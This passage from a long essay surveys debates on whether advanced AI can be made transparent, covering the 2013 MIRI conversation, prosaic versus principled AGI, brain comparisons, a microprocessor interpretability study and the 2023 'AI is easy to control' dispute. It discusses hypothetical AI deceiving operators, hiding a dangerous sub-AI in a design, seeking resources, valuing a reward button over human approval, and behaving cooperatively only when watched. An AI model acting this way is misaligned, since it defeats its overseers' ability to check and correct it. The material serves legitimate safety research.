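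Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use a learned module if people understood the learning algorithm, if the learned numbers were separate from it, and if the module formed beliefs but made no decisions about what to do. He reasoned that reality corrects beliefs. If an AI comes to think that things fall upwards, its healthy parts can notice the mistake, or else the AI stops working. But if an error changes a tenth of its goals, the other nine-tenths can't detect the error from anything the AI observes.

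He was more nervous about methods that mutate policies (rules for choosing actions), run them in simulation and keep whichever worked best. He was most nervous about a policy that controlled how the AI modified itself, and thought it might take another 50 years of research to get anything useful out of such a system. He called the policy learning of 2013 "basically fine" at that level of power, provided nobody used it for self-modification, but the same algorithms would worry him much more on a computer the size of the moon.

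Yudkowsky therefore accepted opaque parts inside a system whose overall design people understood. He was gloomy about building a powerful system out of whatever works and then trying to make it safe. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that designers can separate a system's beliefs from its choices. A network that learns to turn camera images directly into steering movements has no separate module for beliefs unless training happens to produce one.

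### Tests and proofs

In the summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt's position is that statistical methods can be very robust, and that logical ones are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees to do exactly what they say. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel have all been good, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. That matches a standard calculation. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, then after n successes and no failures the chance that the next draw fails is

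1/(n + 2) = 1/1,002.

The calculation assumes that the next draw comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that becomes superintelligent faces conditions its tests never included, so its test results no longer support the guarantee.

He also worried that errors would accumulate. Suppose each self-modification independently has a probability ε of corrupting the AI's goal. The goal then survives n modifications with probability

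(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 1,000, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 modifications and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The figures are invented, but the formula shows why keeping the risk per step small may not be enough. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like a proof at the core of self-modification, so that the AI would not run a new risk at every step.

He wanted to prove theorems about the AI's own reasoning rather than about the outside world, which he thought logic was badly suited to describing. For example, its designers might prove that the AI approximates Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and rely on that reasoning to deal with an uncertain world. He admitted that even this might be impossible, and suggested weaker properties that might be enough.

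Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei similarly suspected that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make a mistake that stopped them from working. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said that it could work without being safe. Steinhardt's reply is convincing for the kinds of change an AI meets before it becomes superintelligent. It is less convincing for changes that only greater ability brings, because a weaker version of the system will never have met them.

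### The linchpin

Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky replied that a program's internal state is often opaque at first, and that people make it partially transparent only later.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an oracle that designs a protein facility to cure malaria. The design includes a small AI, which the oracle leaves in plain view with the label "malaria curing efficiency modulator". People can't follow the explanation but build the facility anyway. Amodei thought that good tools would catch this. They could print out the oracle's predictions about the future, which would differ with and without the small AI. Yudkowsky answered that somebody might have stopped the oracle from looking more than a year ahead, thinking this made it safer.

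Steinhardt asked why an AI's concepts had to be transparent if people could read its predictions. He could talk to Yudkowsky, after all, without seeing his concepts. Yudkowsky replied that the two of them had similar brains and had grown up speaking the same language. If someone asked the AI what colour the sky would be in 20 years, it might answer that nano-machines would have consumed the earth. If asked why, it might produce a 20-page explanation. Amodei said that people could reject the plan and shut the system off as soon as they saw the first answer. This works without anyone understanding the 20 pages, if the AI's answer is honest and the questioner happens to ask about the right thing.

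Yudkowsky then said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin" of their disagreement. Karnofsky added that it also mattered how much developers would want transparency. He expected more advanced AI tools to make many of the hardest problems easier, and thought experimenting on an actual AI was better than working from theory alone.

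Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers had always looked for effective algorithms first, tried to interpret them afterwards, and used them anyway if interpretation was too hard. He believed that something close to his and Bostrom's mortgage example had since happened, because the people building a loan system had not made its criteria a priority. Steinhardt thought that performance and understanding advanced together, since people have to debug a program to get it to work. But debugging requires only enough understanding to fix the faults people notice, and Yudkowsky was worried about the faults they would miss.

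Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed even about decision trees. Yudkowsky said people could understand a single tree by reading it, but needed new tools to understand methods that combine many trees. Steinhardt replied that a tree may split its data along a random hyperplane, a flat boundary through a space of many variables. You can see which side of the boundary a case falls on without knowing what the boundary means.

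Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt answered, "What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around." Yudkowsky thought the newer deep belief networks were less mysterious than older networks because researchers now examined the middle nodes to see what categories the system was forming. He said people were happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. However, trained networks were still largely opaque to their developers in 2025.

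Yudkowsky thought that more effort would lead to Friendly AI only if something about the AI problem itself made transparency easy.

### Prosaic AGI

In 2016, several people from this debate published work on machine learning as it then existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose co-authors included Steinhardt and Christiano, listed five practical research problems related to accidents. At MIRI, Taylor (2016) and her co-authors considered an advanced machine-learning system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computers for the search, but not of one that filled the world with robotic laboratories and badly damaged the biosphere. Taylor and her co-authors asked how the operators could get the system to choose reliably between the two.

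In November of that year, Christiano argued that researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which could replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He thought one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data did surprisingly well compared with approaches that required people to understand how to think.

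With prosaic AGI, people know the design but may not understand the system it produces, which is the case missing from Salamon and her co-authors' forecasts. If developers can build it without new ideas about intelligence, they could do so without learning much about how it thinks or how to control it. Christiano concluded that researchers would gain little by waiting. They could already write down programs that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could yet write code that would make such a system pursue what people want.

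He answered the complaint that nobody knew the details of future systems with a calculation. Suppose the best approach to safety depends entirely on some unknown detail, such as the architecture, and the most likely option has probability p. Researchers who assume that option have probability p of being right, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as effective. If the most likely architecture has a 25% chance, the gain is at most fourfold. That is substantial but doesn't justify doing nothing until the architecture is known.

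He also argued that if AGI came soon, it was more likely to resemble existing systems, and safety research done beforehand would matter more because fewer people would have had time to do any. He guessed that an hour of such research was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived within 15 years. A 10% chance of prosaic AGI could therefore justify much more than 10% of the effort.

### Messy and principled AGI

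Some people at MIRI thought making prosaic AGI safe was probably infeasible. Jessica Taylor tried to explain the disagreement over this by listing the intuitions behind each position. In her terms, messy AGI is the kind people find by gradient descent (the usual method of training neural networks) or brute-force search, while principled AGI rests on theories similar to Bayesian probability.

Both sides agreed that a highly intelligent system could have silly goals, that advanced systems would tend to seek resources and deceive their operators, and that patching individual failures would not fix the underlying problem.

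People on MIRI's side thought that confusing subjects often have simple principles behind them, and that most AI research hides the confusion without removing it. If someone trains a neural network to predict mathematical results, for example, they may get a black box that predicts well while nobody learns how people should reason about mathematics that hasn't been proved yet.

Their model of success was minimax, a procedure for playing games. You assume that your opponent will make the reply that is worst for you, and pick the move whose worst outcome is best. If one move leads to positions worth 3 or 8 and another to positions worth 5 or 6, you pick the second, because its worst outcome is 5 rather than 3. People could have found this procedure by watching themselves think about a game and writing down an idealised version, and anyone who knows it can explain why a program using it made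 a particular move. Taylor's MIRI colleagues hoped for a similar account of intelligence as a whole. Without one, they were suspicious of claims that an AI was pursuing the right goals.

Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, which has a few grand principles, such as evolution, and a vast amount of detail. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that the best way for a system to acquire rules of reasoning was usually to learn them. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and could not expect to invent better methods than everyone else, so he wanted to find safe, equally powerful versions of whatever methods worked.

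Christiano thought that technical problems generally either had a solution or were impossible for a reason people could discover. His example of a real impossibility was close to Yudkowsky's barrel. If a program can easily tell a model's training inputs from the inputs it will meet later, the training data alone cannot show which models will keep working. The two men agreed on this difficulty but drew different conclusions from it. Christiano wanted to keep people involved after training. In principle, a person could spend a day reviewing a decision that a system had made in a second, with help from other AI systems, as long as only a small fraction of decisions needed such review.

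Taylor pointed out a logical difference between the two programmes:

- MIRI needs one design that is both capable and safe.
- Christiano needs, for every capable method, a safe version that is nearly as capable.

A claim about every method is much harder to establish than a claim that one design exists, but this comparison overstates the difficulty of Christiano's task, because he only has to succeed with the methods that developers actually use. He also applied the same logic to the pessimists, whose claim that nobody can make prosaic AGI safe covers every possible solution. He thought their arguments were not nearly rigorous enough to support it.

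Taylor was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach, and thought the two approaches might be combined. Theorists could first find a principled algorithm too slow to run, and others could then train a network to approximate it. People would then understand what the network was meant to compute, but would still have to check whether it did.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, was more pessimistic than either side. He thought people would need a great deal of help to work out what they really valued, and that understanding how to give it would probably take decades even after someone found a promising approach. He also doubted that a safe AI could match an unsafe one, because an AI that serves complicated human values needs more machinery than one that makes paperclips, and people have to design, maintain and secure all of it. He expected safe AI to take longer for many untidy reasons, rather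 than to be ruled out by a neat theorem. If he was right, transparency might be achievable but arrive too late, and he wanted people to look for other ways to reduce the risk.

The dispute continued over Christiano's plan to combine many weak AIs into a strong one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that he could not see how many agents that were not very bright could together produce a powerful understanding without, in effect, "running AGI code that they don't understand". Each part could be simple enough to follow while the whole remained opaque. Christiano replied that his argument did not depend on good parts making a good whole. He argued that particular pressures cause systems to go wrong, and he meant to combine the agents in a way that added ability without adding such pressures. His argument for safety does not require people to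 fully understand the system, but someone would still have to verify that the pressures were absent.

### An outside assessment of MIRI's theory

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. This research aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One topic was how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what you know but would take too long to work out, such as the trillionth digit of pi. Another was how a system could reason reliably about a more powerful system without simulating it.

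As Dewey put the case for this work, small mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic, and people who lack a satisfying account of reasoning will make many mistakes. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but could not find an example of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. A neural network that predicts its next input could perhaps be described as an approximation to an ideal predictor, but he doubted that the description would help anyone understand how the network worked or how it might fail.

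| Dewey's question | His estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the theory apply to advanced AI systems? | About 25% |
| Would a mature theory help significantly if people did little other safety research? | About 20% |
| Would it help significantly, given the other research people could do? | About 10% |

His estimate fell at the last step because he thought training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. If people endorsed every step, a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps they had endorsed. But this assumes that the steps people see are the ones that produce the decision, and somebody would have to check that, as with any system that reports its own reasons.

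Dewey also counted the lack of support from other AI researchers against the theory. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers, and they generally saw little potential in the work for reducing the risks. Dewey acknowledged as a counterexample that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was an important advance in philosophy. Because MIRI's staff were thoughtful and knew the subject well, he also thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. He favoured enough funding to keep the work going at about its existing size.

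Nate Soares of MIRI replied with a comparison to the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. The choice looked minor, but it was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares wanted a theory that would help developers avoid choices like this early on. He thought most flawed AGI projects would probably produce a system that did not work, or one that its developers could see was unsafe but did not know how to fix, rather than end in catastrophe.

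The example shows that early choices can matter, but C's designers completely understood both of their options. Developers who train a network don't have that understanding of what they will get. They could use a theory of ideal reasoning to work out what the network ought to do, but they would need some other way to find out what it does.

### What became of the bet

AI developers built on deep learning, and MIRI's approach did not replace it. In an online discussion around 2021, a critic said that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost heavily. The reply from MIRI's side conceded that Yudkowsky had not foreseen how important neural networks would become. It also conceded that MIRI had looked for an approach that would be easier to make safe, because it thought nobody could make deep learning safe in its existing form. MIRI had expected this to fail, but thought the potential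 benefit was large enough to justify trying.

The reply denied that MIRI had lost a bet about opacity. It argued that if MIRI had predicted that deep learning would be too opaque to make safe, and researchers had then made it safe, that would count against MIRI's view of the problem. Instead, the methods MIRI distrusted were the ones that worked. The distinction is fair, because the success of deep learning is strong evidence against the idea that capable AI needs a theory of intelligence first, but provides little evidence about whether people can make a trained system safe without understanding it.

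MIRI later moved away from technical research. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the turn towards policy and public outreach, and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem quickly enough. In 2008, Yudkowsky had wanted building AI to be an exact art. In their 2025 book, he and Soares described modern AI as something people grow rather than craft, and by then he was arguing about what to do with such systems.

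### Would a designed AGI have been readable?

Even if MIRI had found its theory, an AGI built on it would have had to learn an enormous amount about the world. Someone reading a million learned regularities at one a minute would need more than eight working years. On this objection, it hardly matters whether an AGI is designed or trained, because either kind would contain more knowledge than anyone could read.

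This is a strong objection to the idea that a person could read the whole system, but Yudkowsky had not asked for that. He would accept a vision module full of learned numbers if people understood the algorithm that updated them and the module did not choose actions. A designed AGI could have a learning procedure with proven properties and a goal stored in a known place, whatever else it contained. A trained network has neither by default, and its designers do not know whether it has goals or where it would store them.

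The objection is stronger when applied to the goal itself. Suppose the designers write "do not harm any person" and can read those words in the system's memory. They also need to know what the system counts as a person. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. He argued that whether she was a person was a question of values, so an AI would not arrive at the human answer just by learning to predict the world. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought "person" was a natural category, which would make it easier for an AI to learn. On either view, the goal's meaning depends on a learned concept, so the designers of a principled AGI would have to find that concept among everything the system had learned and check it. Anyone trying to interpret a trained network faces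 much the same task.

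## The comparison with the human brain

When Steinhardt told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he could talk to him without seeing his concepts, he was using the human brain as a guide to how people might deal with an AI. Others also made this comparison and drew three different conclusions. Some expected AGI to be opaque because the human brain, the only known general intelligence, is opaque. Some thought people could tolerate an opaque AGI because they already trust one another without reading brains. And some held that a neural network is far less opaque than a brain because anyone who has the network can read, copy and change every weight in it.

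### A single precedent

The argument that advanced AI would be opaque starts from the claims that the human brain is the only known general intelligence and that nobody understands how it works. It also relies on the assumption that an AGI would share whatever makes the brain hard to understand.

In his 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser supported the claim that people know little about how the brain works. People can observe a brain's inputs, such as light and sound, and the resulting behaviour. They also know some of the connections between the two, for example that someone will usually duck or block a bat swung at their eyes. But he thought researchers had barely begun to work out the algorithms that turn inputs into behaviour, even for vision, where they had made the most progress.

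This is why he said that a whole brain emulation built in 2013 would be mostly a black box, even though a computer would hold every bit of it. He thought neuroscience would probably make a lot of progress before anyone built an emulation, and that a working one would then speed up the science, so the brain would quickly become more transparent. On this view, how opaque the brain is depends on what people know at the time, and an AGI that arrives later might benefit from what they have learned by then.

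Emulation alone might not bring that understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay written and revised in the mid-2010s, Brian Tomasik described work on emulation as mostly "copying without insight". He compared it to running Windows on a different machine. Several programs do this by imitating the hardware that Windows expects, but he knew of no fully reverse-engineered version of Windows. Salamon and her co-authors had forecast that if intelligence is simple enough, researchers would understand the brain before they could copy it. If Tomasik is right, they could also copy the brain before understanding it, and might never understand it.

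Tomasik thought the brain was easier to understand at some levels than at others. He found cognitive psychology often more useful for designing AI than the study of cells, because it describes what mental systems do, whereas the wiring is "neuronal spaghetti". So it is too strong to say that nobody understands the brain, though it is fair to say that nobody can explain most of what people do in terms of neurons.

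The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AGI will resemble the brain. All human brains follow roughly the same design, so billions of them amount to one example. Suppose every possible proportion of opaque systems among general intelligences was equally likely beforehand. The rule that Yudkowsky's barrel illustrated then gives a probability of

(1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3

that the next general intelligence will be opaque, up from 1/2 before anyone looked at the brain. Even this small shift assumes that the next one comes out of the same barrel, and a machine that engineers build may not.

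The precedent of the human brain adds little once someone has a view on whether AGI will be designed or trained. There is good reason to expect a trained AGI to be opaque, because ordinary training, like evolution, doesn't favour systems that are easy to understand. That reason would be just as good if people understood the brain perfectly. If developers work from a theory of reasoning instead, the brain is poor evidence about the result.

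### Machines that copy the brain

The precedent of the human brain should be most relevant to neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular brain. Yet some people thought neuromorphic AI would be easier to control than AI built on mathematical principles.

Tomasik set out arguments on both sides. In favour of mathematical AI, he noted that its behaviour and goals would be more transparent, and that it seemed easier to specify how the system should keep its goals as it changed. He also worried that neuromorphic AI might speed up the arrival of mathematical AI and leave people less time to work out how to control it.

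In favour of neuromorphic AI, he pointed out that people already understand human psychology, norms and behaviour, whereas a mathematical AI could be completely alien and therefore unpredictable. He thought mathematical AI might also be more prone to unexpected breakthroughs that suddenly raised its intelligence. If neuromorphic AIs came first, they could think faster than people and help with the problem of preserving goals, which he assumed would eventually need mathematical AI.

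Tomasik concluded that mathematical AI has "a better best case but also a worse worst case". Someone who thinks the future would be worthless if an AI's goals drifted might prefer mathematical AI, because it is more likely to keep its goals fixed. Tomasik cared more about avoiding terrible outcomes, so the choice was less clear to him.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom strongly favored mathematical AI, partly because he thought that neuromorphic AIs, unlike emulations, would not have human motivations by default. Tomasik was puzzled by Bostrom's confidence. He thought that whether they would have human motivations depended on how the brain encodes motivations and which parts of it the developers copied. A workshop at the 2011 Singularity Summit had ranked neuromorphic AI as more controllable than mathematical AI that was not designed to be friendly, but less controllable than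 mathematical AI that was. The participants' combined estimate of the chance of a good outcome was the same, 14%, for brain emulation or neuromorphic AI as for mathematical AI.

Each side relied on a different kind of transparency. People could understand the mechanism of a mathematical AI by reading its goals, if its designers had written them down. With a neuromorphic AI, they would rely on long experience of similar creatures and might know nothing about the mechanism. Tomasik, for example, thought people already knew that emulations would pursue some things and avoid others, would usually want to colonise space, and might have human moral sympathies, depending on how far someone had edited them from the original person. He could predict this without neuroscience, but the prediction becomes less reliable with every edit.

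In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for making AGI safe and considered human-like designs among the most promising in the long term. Part of the appeal is that nobody would have to write human values down. Some neural networks had learned to classify things much as people do, so an AGI of this kind might learn moral principles too complex to state as rules. Another proposal used an architecture called LIDA, in which many small processes each detect one kind of information. Some would detect morally relevant facts and form coalitions with other processes to bring them to the system's attention.

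But Sotala and Yampolskiy could not say how human-like an AGI would need to be. Even a fairly small departure from the normal brain might give it values that most people would find undesirable, and getting the details right might require an extensive understanding of the brain. If so, developers would need the understanding they had hoped to do without, and the approach would lose much of its appeal.

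A perfect copy would not be safe either. A few people have argued that human extinction would be desirable, and an AGI that reasoned about ethics just as people do might agree with them. People often abuse power, and a relatively small brain injury can greatly change someone's behaviour. As Sotala and Yampolskiy put it, "the 'safe *Homo sapiens*' problem also remains unsolved". They thought engineers could plausibly remove such faults from a human-like AGI, but the human mind is messy, and it might be hard to change it while keeping its values good. In a LIDA-like system, good behaviour depends on the right coalitions winning every time, which may be impossible to ensure after a drastic change. Developers who left the system alone might lose out to others whose AGIs were easier to improve. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that a sufficiently human-like AGI might be relatively safe, but less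 safe than one that worked out what people value and acted on it.

### Trusting people without reading their brains

People hire surgeons, elect politicians and get into taxis without knowing what is happening in the neurons of the person in charge. They can ask for reasons, but the answers may be wrong. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and when the experimenters asked about position directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

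Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, argued in a 2018 interview against making AI systems explain themselves. People can't explain how they do most things, he said, and asking them why they hired someone forces them to make up a story. He thought regulators should judge a system by how it performs. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argued that critics who demand detailed transparency from algorithms apply a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too.

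The argument assumes that whatever makes opacity tolerable in people would also make it tolerable in machines. That assumption is reasonable for a system with one narrow job, such as reading X-rays, because a hospital can measure how often it is wrong. Weller had said much the same about driverless cars. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence shows that a fluent explanation is a poor safeguard, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

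The comparison is weaker for AGI because people base their trust in one another on shared biology, long acquaintance and limits on any one person's power, as well as on performance.

People leave much unsaid because their shared biology fills it in, which was part of Yudkowsky's answer to Steinhardt. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. An AGI might accept the moral premise that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly for the sake of some other good if the person is going to die within a microsecond anyway. The premise seems fairly harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the AGI redefines its units of time so that a thousand years counts as a moment. No human has ever been able to change their own sense of time like this, so nobody would think to check, and the difference between the AGI's concept of time and ours might not show until it was too late.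 Sotala and Yampolskiy make the same point about values in general. An AGI might behave as if it had human values while the processes behind its behaviour were very different from a person's, and it could then act very unexpectedly in a new situation.

Acquaintance with a person rests partly on that person's record and partly on general experience of people. An employer hiring a surgeon can look at years of supervised training, and also knows roughly how surgeons behave when they are tired, ambitious or afraid of being sued. An AI system can build up a record much faster, since developers can run thousands of copies on test cases. But that record covers only the version they tested, in conditions like those of the tests, and there is no general experience of AGIs to draw on.

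People can also stop checking a system's advice after using it for a long time. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a warning about APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. As the medical profession came to trust it, doctors might start to follow its recommendations automatically, and challenging those recommendations might become increasingly difficult. Officials already follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and following an AGI's advice would protect them even better. This trust could keep growing without anyone learning more about whether the system was reliable.

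The most important difference is probably power. Someone who cheats their neighbours usually has to go on living among people who are about as strong and clever as they are and can punish them. Some writers hoped that AGIs would learn to cooperate for the same reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that this reasoning holds only if the players are roughly equal in strength. They added that even among equals, the best strategy in evolutionary terms is to appear cooperative and act selfishly when nobody will find out. They cited psychological research in which people who felt powerful treated the less powerful as objects to manipulate, tended to ignore social norms and felt less compassion for others' suffering. If people behave like that, their good behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how an AGI without equals would behave, even one with a human-like mind.

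Power also affects transparency. In a world of competing AGIs, each might have to let the others inspect it before they would deal with it. But Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that this pressure lasts only as long as an AGI needs the others more than they need it.

### What full access to a chip revealed

If AGI lacks the safeguards that make opaque people tolerable, it may have a different one. Nobody can read out all the connections in a living human brain or run it twice from the same starting point, but developers can do both with a neural network. Whether this makes the network much less opaque depends on how far access leads to understanding. Jonas and Kording tested this on a machine that people already understood in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Kording also co-wrote Lillicrap's essay on understanding neural networks.

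They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. That team then built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation recorded the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for any brain. The chip was also much simpler than a brain, with only one kind of transistor and no randomness.

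Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up with nobody playing. Then they applied standard neuroscience methods and asked whether the results came close to what electrical engineering students learn about a processor. Students learn that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the contents of a few small stores called registers or sends data elsewhere. They also learn that the part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

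One method was to damage the chip and see what stopped working, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped one. The rest, a little under half, made no difference.

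Jonas and Kording wrote that the natural conclusion, that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors", was "grossly misleading", because those transistors perform simple functions, such as adding, that one game happened to need and the others did not. They recalled a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had imagined colleagues trying to understand radios by shooting metal particles at many of them and recording which damaged parts went with which faults.

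The other methods gave similarly misleading or limited results:

| What they did | What they found | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as ones that store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The five examples they showed had no direct role in setting brightness |
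| Looked for transistors that switched together | Almost nothing in pairs, but strong patterns in larger groups | Brains show similar patterns, so the patterns reveal little about how either one works |
| Averaged the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Tested whether one region's past helped to predict another's future | Several real influences | In *Pitfall*, the test missed an obvious influence of one part on the registers |
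| Reduced all the activity to six underlying signals | Matches with the chip's clock and with the signal for reading or writing memory | The matches did not explain how the chip processes information |

The last of these was in a sense a success, because the clock and the memory signal are real and important. But Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew. Someone who had never heard of a processor clock would have found a regular pulse and had to guess its purpose.

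Jonas and Kording discussed several standards for understanding a system. Lazebnik's was the ability to fix the system when it breaks. Another was the ability to describe a part so exactly that someone could replace it with an artificial one. A third, from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, divides understanding into three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it uses, and the way its physical parts carry out that procedure. The people who train a neural network usually know the problem, since they chose the training task, and they can read every weight. But they don't know the procedure, which the methods also failed to recover from the chip.

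The study does not prove that access is useless, since the simulation could not have been run without a complete map of the connections. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied standard methods naively, to three games that were only starting up. They thought they would have learned much more if they could also have controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or if they had known that processors contain adders and looked for them. They believed a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches neuroscientists were using.

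Anyone studying a neural network has some of these advantages, since they can choose the input freely and calculate how much each weight contributes to an output. But people designed the chip in modules, and its engineers can say what each one does. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that even if scientists are satisfied with their account of a single neuron, they don't know what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's could summarise the brain's workings. Training may not produce neat modules either, so someone who searches a network for its "adders" may be looking for parts that don't exist.

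By 2017 researchers had made some progress in understanding networks that classify images, but more complex networks were still completely opaque. Jonas and Kording also reversed the argument from precedent, suggesting that this opacity may be a sign that the brain will be hard to understand too, if it learns in anything like the same way.

### The white-box argument of 2023

In 2023, when language models had made the question urgent, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope revived the claim that networks are more open than brains. Their essay *AI is easy to control* repeatedly called AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes", and it put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

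Belrose and Pope's main claim was about control. They argued that if people could observe and change everything in a human brain, they could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Since people can't do this, they have to shape children from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Developers can make the calculation for an AI. They can also reset the system's memory after each experiment and run it again under identical conditions, which psychologists can't do with people.

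The calculation they had in mind is gradient descent, which changes each weight w according to

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the training examples, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising a weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and with η at 0.1 the procedure lowers the weight by 0.02. It does this for every weight at once, and nobody needs to know what any of them does. This makes the white-box argument stronger than it first appears, because it can succeed even if access never leads to understanding.

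In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) was tired of arguing about the terms "black box" and "white box", which different fields use differently. He wanted everyone to stop using them and instead agree on two facts, one of which is that developers can view all of a language model's billions of weights and perform gradient descent on them. Nobody can do this even with a mouse's brain, which has far too many neurons to measure and control at once.

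The other fact is that a language model's behaviour is hard to explain. If a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, Byrnes thought it might take decades of work to give a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch to the left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably work out why fairly quickly. Programmers could often explain an odd behaviour in ordinary software within minutes. Byrnes did not think either fact was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

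Another response, *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, put the objection more bluntly, describing a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. Its author agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, and that people could probably work these systems out eventually, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope. Kaj Sotala, the co-author of the 2015 survey, was more optimistic. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he guessed from the results so far that in less than a decade researchers would have a fairly rigorous way to answer questions like the one about the apple, provided developers didn't keep switching to completely different kinds of model.

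This gap may not matter much if gradient descent can control a network that nobody understands, but gradient descent only reduces the error that developers measure. Sam Marks, who agreed with Belrose and Pope that access to the weights was an advantage, gave an example in the same discussion. Suppose human judges train an AI by pressing a "thumbs-up" button when they are happy with it. If they always press it exactly when they are happy, an AI that cares about their happiness and one that cares about the button do equally well in training, so nothing in the data favours the one people want. Marks thought it wasn't obvious which of them training would produce. Someone who could read the AI's goals might be able to tell the two apart, which is a reason to want understanding as well as control.

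Belrose and Pope were also encouraged by how well child-rearing works. Parents have no access to their children's brains, but most children grow up to share their culture's values and treat others reasonably well. This seems to imply that developers, who can change an AI's weights directly, should do better. Byrnes replied that children turn out this way mostly because of evolution. People are born with drives that make them want to fit in and imitate those they admire. He thought saying that parents raise children to be kind adults was nearly as absurd as saying that they raise them to have four-chambered hearts. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, the success of child-rearing depends on human biology, which an AI lacks.

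Marks doubted the comparison for a different reason. He thought people might learn to value cooperation with one another because they grow up among many others of similar ability. AI systems may deal mostly with other AI systems, so if the analogy holds at all, they would come to care about each other and not about us.

Byrnes objected mainly that Belrose and Pope had drawn their evidence from language models, whereas he expected the most powerful AI to work more like a brain. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works on an answer, but a brain changes as it thinks. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question needs the changes from the first five minutes to make progress in the next five. If an AGI learned like that, the results of an experiment on it would be open to question once it had learned something new, even from reading a newspaper. Controlling what it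 sees would also give developers less control over what it thinks, because it could form new ideas without new input, as a person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed.

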